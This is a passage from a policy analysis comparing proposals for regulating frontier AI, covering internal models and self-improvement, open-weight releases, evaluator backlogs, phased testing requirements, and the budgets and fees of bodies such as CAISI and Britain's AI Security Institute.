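A rule about releases doesn't cover a model that only the developer's own staff use. Such a model can still do damage. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during an internal evaluation. An internal model can also help build its successors, which several proposals now treat as a separate danger, called recursive self-improvement.

The compulsory evaluation OpenAI proposes applies before public release, so it would miss a model used only inside the company. OpenAI's proposed periodic technical assessments would cover powerful internal models, but CAISI could only pass the findings to policymakers. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, also applies to releases. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company's risk reports would have to include internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones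 it sells, so hiding one would be a violation. It is less clear whether an agency could then restrict the model's use inside the company, because the remedies refer to "deployment".

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest because it would also require tests before internal use. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend internal use, but only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Cantwell would require companies to report unsafe self-improvement, but has not yet proposed what should happen after a report.

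In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one, and said that Anthropic would begin with its own 14-day wait.

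A wait of 14 days would leave time for the British institute's quickest set of tests, but little time to respond to the results. The longer period would allow a thorough examination. A waiting period alone doesn't determine what happens if the results are bad, so it would have to be combined with one of the other powers. It is also hard for outsiders to enforce. An engineer who asks a new model to find a mistake in training software has arguably used it to improve its successor, and only someone inside the company would know.

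### A model anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an emergency order, a fine or a court case can punish the developer but can't recall the copies. The timing of the decision to stop a release therefore matters much more than it does for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers.

The case for delaying a release depends partly on whether the developer could later withdraw the model, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause $1 billion of harm for each month that criminals could use it. Another month of testing would settle the question but cost the public $50 million in lost benefits. If the developer could withdraw the model after one month, releasing it now would cause an expected $20 million of harm, which is less than the cost of waiting. If criminals could keep using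 downloaded copies for two years, the expected harm would be $480 million, and immediate release would make sense only if the chance of danger were below about 0.2%.

The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts suit this case best, because both require a check before release. OpenAI's plan would provide a warning, but the developer could publish the weights anyway. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer could publish its safety report on the same day as the model, so the Secretary might have no time to act unless a verification body had already warned of a danger. Most of Anthropic's remedies would come too late, though the threat of a ban on its next model might make a developer more careful. Cantwell's framework requires federal standards to cover open-source models but doesn't specify how.

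Both companies also propose assessing the risk of a system as the developer deploys it, with its safeguards in place. This would understate the danger of a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, announced a related bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Without that ability, a developer could not carry out a later order to stop a model running on its own servers. If the duty also covered copies on other people's computers, no developer of a powerful open model could meet it.

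None of these designs would stop a foreign developer from publishing a model in its own country. An American regulator could have banned US companies from offering Kimi K3, for example, but people could still have downloaded it from servers elsewhere. Blocking a release therefore protects the public most when the model is much more capable than any model people can already download.

### An evaluator that runs out of time

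OpenAI's plan would let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that the requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If five developers each released four models a year that needed a full evaluation, and CAISI had two teams that took six weeks per model, the teams could complete about 17 of the 20 evaluations, and around three models would be released unexamined. Developers might even gain by submitting their models at the same time.

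Under the MONITOR Act's approach, the same shortage would delay those models instead. Developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a better-funded regulator, but the public would wait for useful products because of a staffing problem. This problem wouldn't arise under the FRONTIER Act, which requires no test before release. If a verification body needed more time, the model would stay in use. Cantwell's continuous testing would presumably work similarly unless Congress added a deadline.

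Anthropic treats giving evaluators too little time as a violation in itself, which gives the developer a reason to hand over the model early. But this depends on somebody complaining. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may say that three weeks were enough, and an overstretched evaluator could blame its own delays on the developer. Evaluators inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would have less need for a deadline because they could start before the model was finished.

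American drug law once worked much as OpenAI proposes. Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60-day period. While the application was pending, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold.

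The case is a strong reason not to allow a release just because a review deadline has passed, but it is only one case, and slow reviews have also kept useful drugs from patients. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund extra reviewers, and the FDA has worked to target dates. If the FDA misses a target date, the drug still has to wait for approval.

For AI, what happens when an evaluator misses its deadline could depend on whether the developer can reverse the release. A company still waiting for its results could offer the model from its own servers, with monitoring and a duty to withdraw it if the results were bad, but could not yet publish the weights. Developers of open models would object, correctly, that this favours their closed competitors, so a legislature that adopted the rule should give the evaluator enough staff to finish on time.

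## In what order could requirements come in, and what would they cost?

A compulsory test needs a method that works, people who can run it, and officials who understand the results. If testing becomes compulsory before these exist, developers will wait in a queue or pass a test that proves little. Most proposals therefore phase in requirements. The EU instead set dates for its rules on high-risk AI systems first, and had to postpone them when the standards and authorities were not ready.

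### Four published sequences

In 2024 Anthropic wanted practice runs to establish, before any test became compulsory, whether the test works, whether companies can feasibly run it, and whether an outsider can validate it. The company warned that a test that was easy to run but measured safety badly would achieve nothing, and that an accurate test that was hard to run would favour rich developers.

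*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a longer path. Companies would first give the government the results of their own tests. Independent testers, such as AI safety institutes, would later examine the models too, and regulators might eventually decide whether to authorise a release. Regulators who weren't satisfied with the results could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Rules on training would also tighten in stages. A developer would at first only notify the government of a very large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and in time might need approval to start.

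OpenAI's 2026 plan starts by strengthening CAISI, which would do the testing. Congress would make it permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to computers cleared for classified work. Engineers from industry could serve there for limited periods. OpenAI wants each new responsibility to come with the staff, money and legal authority to carry it out.

The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper, published jointly with academics, would place the first duties only on well-resourced developers. Technical bodies would set thresholds and test methods, so that these could change without a new statute. A new regulator might follow, but setting one up would probably take several years, and ministers could impose penalties in the meantime. The institute consulted people from companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta before publishing the paper.

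| Proposal | Starts with | Moves on to | What triggers the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Practice runs | A small set of compulsory tests | Tests that work and that outsiders can validate |
| Belfield, 2024 | Companies' own tests | Outside tests, then authorisation | More capable and riskier models |
| Tony Blair Institute, 2024 | Duties on large developers, a stronger institute | Possibly a new regulator | Better standards and understanding of the risks |
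| OpenAI, 2026 | Building up CAISI | Compulsory evaluation by CAISI | Enough expertise and capacity at CAISI |

The triggers could conflict. If models became much better at helping with biological weapons while CAISI was still recruiting biologists, Belfield's trigger would require stricter rules at once, but OpenAI's would postpone them until the biologists arrived.

### The argument that gradual is too slow

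If the pace METR measured in November 2026 held, the length of task AI models can complete would double ten times during a three-year schedule, growing about a thousandfold. Nobody knows whether that pace will continue, but a legislature that plans for today's models will probably be regulating much more capable ones by the last stage. Hammond takes this view in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He writes that AI progresses "geometrically, with no signs of slowing" and calls the prospect of AI that automates its own research an urgent question of national readiness.

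A schedule built around releases may also start too late. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that some models may keep learning after release, until their original tests are no longer relevant. It recommends that governments step in before the pre-release testing stage.

Gradual plans can also stall. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, wrote that Britain and the EU were both choosing lighter regulation than they had once planned, although research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, where she works, and by others found that the public wanted stricter controls. A government that promises a binding stage later can quietly drop it when the political mood changes.

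Moving fast also causes problems. For example, the White House's deadline for hiring outside auditors is in December, a month before the standards those auditors will presumably apply are due.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the law treats each duty separately. Developers can report incidents, keep test records and give an institute access to their models before anyone has perfected a test. An emergency power to stop a model can also come early, because officials would use it rarely and have to justify each use. A rule that every model must pass tests before it goes on sale should come last, because it needs much better tests than exist now.

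### Conditions for each stage

The following schedule combines the published proposals and adds conditions that someone could check.

| Stage | What should be in place first | Who would certify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and access | A few officials able to read the reports | The legislature, when it passes the law |
| Trial runs without penalties | A written test method and a secure place to use it | The AI safety institute |
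| Compulsory tests, with action on verified dangers | Separate teams reach the same conclusions, find dangers hidden in trial models, and finish on time | A reviewer outside the institute |
| Approval before release | Passes have predicted safe behaviour after release, and the queue is short | The legislature, on the reviewer's advice |

The conditions for making tests compulsory matter most, because a mistake in a compulsory test can keep a harmless product off the market or let a dangerous one through. Trial runs can show whether those conditions are met. If two teams test how much the same model helps with cyberattacks and disagree about whether it crosses the threshold, the method needs more work before a penalty depends on it.

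OpenAI does not name anyone to certify that CAISI is ready. CAISI shouldn't decide alone, since it might declare itself ready to win a larger budget, or not ready to avoid blame. Developers shouldn't decide either, because they would usually gain from a delay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar objection to the government's voluntary cyber tests, in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they don't depend on developers' money.

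Such a centre could also judge whether a test was ready to become compulsory. It would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department pays for much of its work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could check CAISI's staffing and how long models wait for testing.

Each stage also needs a date. The EU's schedule had dates but no check on readiness, while OpenAI's plan has a readiness condition but no date. A law could start each stage on a fixed day unless the reviewer reported that a condition had not been met. In that case, the legislature would have to publish the reason and set a new date, which would make it harder to postpone the requirement indefinitely without anyone noticing.

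### Sector regulators that could start now

A regulator is ready to require AI tests if it has legal power over the product and staff who can judge the evidence. Some already have both, at least for part of their field.

| Field | Power today | Skill today | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Can keep a device off the market | Long experience of trials, less of general-purpose models | Require tests on local patients now |
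| Driverless cars in California | Can restrict or withdraw permits | Experience with crash and incident reports | Require results for each type of road now |
| Banking | Can examine banks and demand corrections | Strong on credit models, weaker on chatbots and agents | Keep testing credit models, begin trial runs for agents |
| Recruitment software in Britain | General equality and data protection law only | No dedicated regulator | Decide who is responsible |
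| Education software in Britain | No dedicated regulator | No dedicated regulator | Decide who is responsible |

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, is probably the furthest along. Its *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) says that its programme for trying out AI devices is "not a route to market". Companies and officials can therefore discover that a test doesn't work without exposing patients to an unsafe product. The regulator could then make the tests that work a condition of sale, starting with one kind of product, such as triage assistants.

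Many other British regulators lacked money, powers or AI expertise when the Tony Blair Institute wrote its paper in September 2024. The paper compared the £10 million the government had set aside to build up existing regulators' skills with the £400 million promised to the AI safety institute by the end of the decade. The safety institute's work is useful to all the regulators, but giving it forty times as much money is hard to justify if regulators are to do most product tests.

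More money would let a regulator hire specialists, but only Parliament can give it authority over software that rejects job applicants. Parliament could begin by naming a responsible body for recruitment and education, which would cost little and give the AI Security Institute someone to pass its methods to.

### Passing methods from an institute to a regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended in 2024 that regulators specify what they want to learn from tests. Developers seem open to such guidance. Elliot Jones, who worked on the institute's study, told the Lawfare podcast that companies and academics "would love regulators to tell them" which evaluations they need.

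Suppose a medicines regulator wants to know whether a triage assistant takes account of what a patient said earlier. An AI safety institute could build a general test that puts an important fact near the start of a long conversation and checks whether the model uses it at the end. The medicines regulator would supply medical facts, such as a penicillin allergy, and a bank regulator could use the same software with a customer's report of a stolen card. Staff from both regulators would run the first tests with the institute's testers. The regulators or accredited laboratories could then run the tests alone, while the institute replaced questions that had leaked or become too easy.

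The software is the easiest part to share. The Tony Blair Institute thought regulators could also use the AI safety institute's access to models and what it learned from developers, but only if the law allowed the safety institute to pass that information on and protected trade secrets. A regulator that wants its own secret test questions needs people who can write and update them, so it would be cheaper for a small regulator to share a set with others.

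### Public budgets

The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year. This is a useful but rough guide, because it covers running a whole regulatory system and the institute expected that AI specialists and computing power might push the figure higher.

Britain's AI Security Institute has well under that amount. Its ministry, DSIT, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. The institute's share of the £500 million package announced in 2026 may add to its budget. If Parliament also wanted the institute to license testers, inspect companies and defend its decisions in court, it would need much more.

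CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It can presumably get some help from its parent body, NIST, which must spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*.

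In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and also proposed lifting a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew both. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only sets a limit, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

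CAISI would need more than money to be ready. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in. ABC News also reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. An outside reviewer would find it hard to certify that such an agency was ready to test every frontier model.

### Fees and levies

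Companies could pay some of the cost instead of taxpayers. The US Food and Drug Administration charges companies more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority takes no taxpayer money and charges the firms it regulates yearly fees, which are generally higher for larger firms. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Tony Blair Institute have suggested that the AI industry contribute in some way.

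A fee for each test would make a regulator's income rise with its workload, but it would also give developers a reason to describe a new model as a minor update that needs no test. A yearly levy on revenue would avoid that problem and let the regulator hire permanent staff. For example, if five developers had combined revenue of £50 billion, a levy of 0.2% would raise £100 million.

A flat fee for product-level tests would burden small companies most. The FDA charges small device makers less, and an AI regulator could do the same. The company selling the triage assistant would still pay for its trial, which could cost far more than the fee. Several companies could split that expense by sharing a trial.

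### Developers' costs

Belfield expects compliance to cost frontier developers a "small fraction" of what they spend on development, because only companies with huge computing budgets would cross the threshold. He gives no figure, but Brundage and colleagues' estimates for outside audits offer limited support. A moderately deep audit, at $1 million, would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's main duties begin.

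That leaves out the developer's own testers, the computing power they use, and the engineers who answer outsiders' questions. Belfield also assumed in 2024 that each company would train a frontier model only once or twice a year. Anthropic alone released at least four versions of Mythos in 2026, though some may not have needed a separate large training run. If the law requires a full test of each version, the cost will grow with the number of versions.

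Delay could cost developers more than any of this, and it depends largely on how many testers the public body has.

### How a queue grows

In an invented example, developers release 24 models a year, and one team needs 21 working days to test each. That makes 504 team-days of work. A team works 220 days a year, so the institute needs 2.3 teams, or three in practice.

Three teams can do 660 team-days, so they have some time to spare. They could still fall behind for a while if several developers released models together. If six models arrived on the same day, three would wait 21 working days before a team could start on them.

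Now suppose that the number of releases grows and the institute still has three teams.

| Releases a year | Team-days of work | Teams needed | Wait for a new model after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 504 | 3 | None, if releases are evenly spaced | None |
| 36 | 756 | 4 | 32 working days | 64 working days |
| 48 | 1,008 | 5 | 116 working days | 232 working days |

If releases doubled, the wait for a test would grow from nothing to 116 working days, or about six months, within a year. After two years, a new model would wait more than a year for its test to begin. If the law let developers release models once a deadline had passed, many models would go on sale untested instead.

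Hiring after a backlog has formed clears it slowly. If releases doubled and the institute took six months to add two teams, it would by then be 174 team-days behind. Five teams can do 1,100 team-days of work a year, only 92 more than the new models require, so the backlog would take almost two years to clear.

A quick screen would help more. If half of the 48 releases were minor updates that needed only five days each, the total would fall to 624 team-days, which three teams could just manage. But the institute would have to tell minor updates from major ones within five days.
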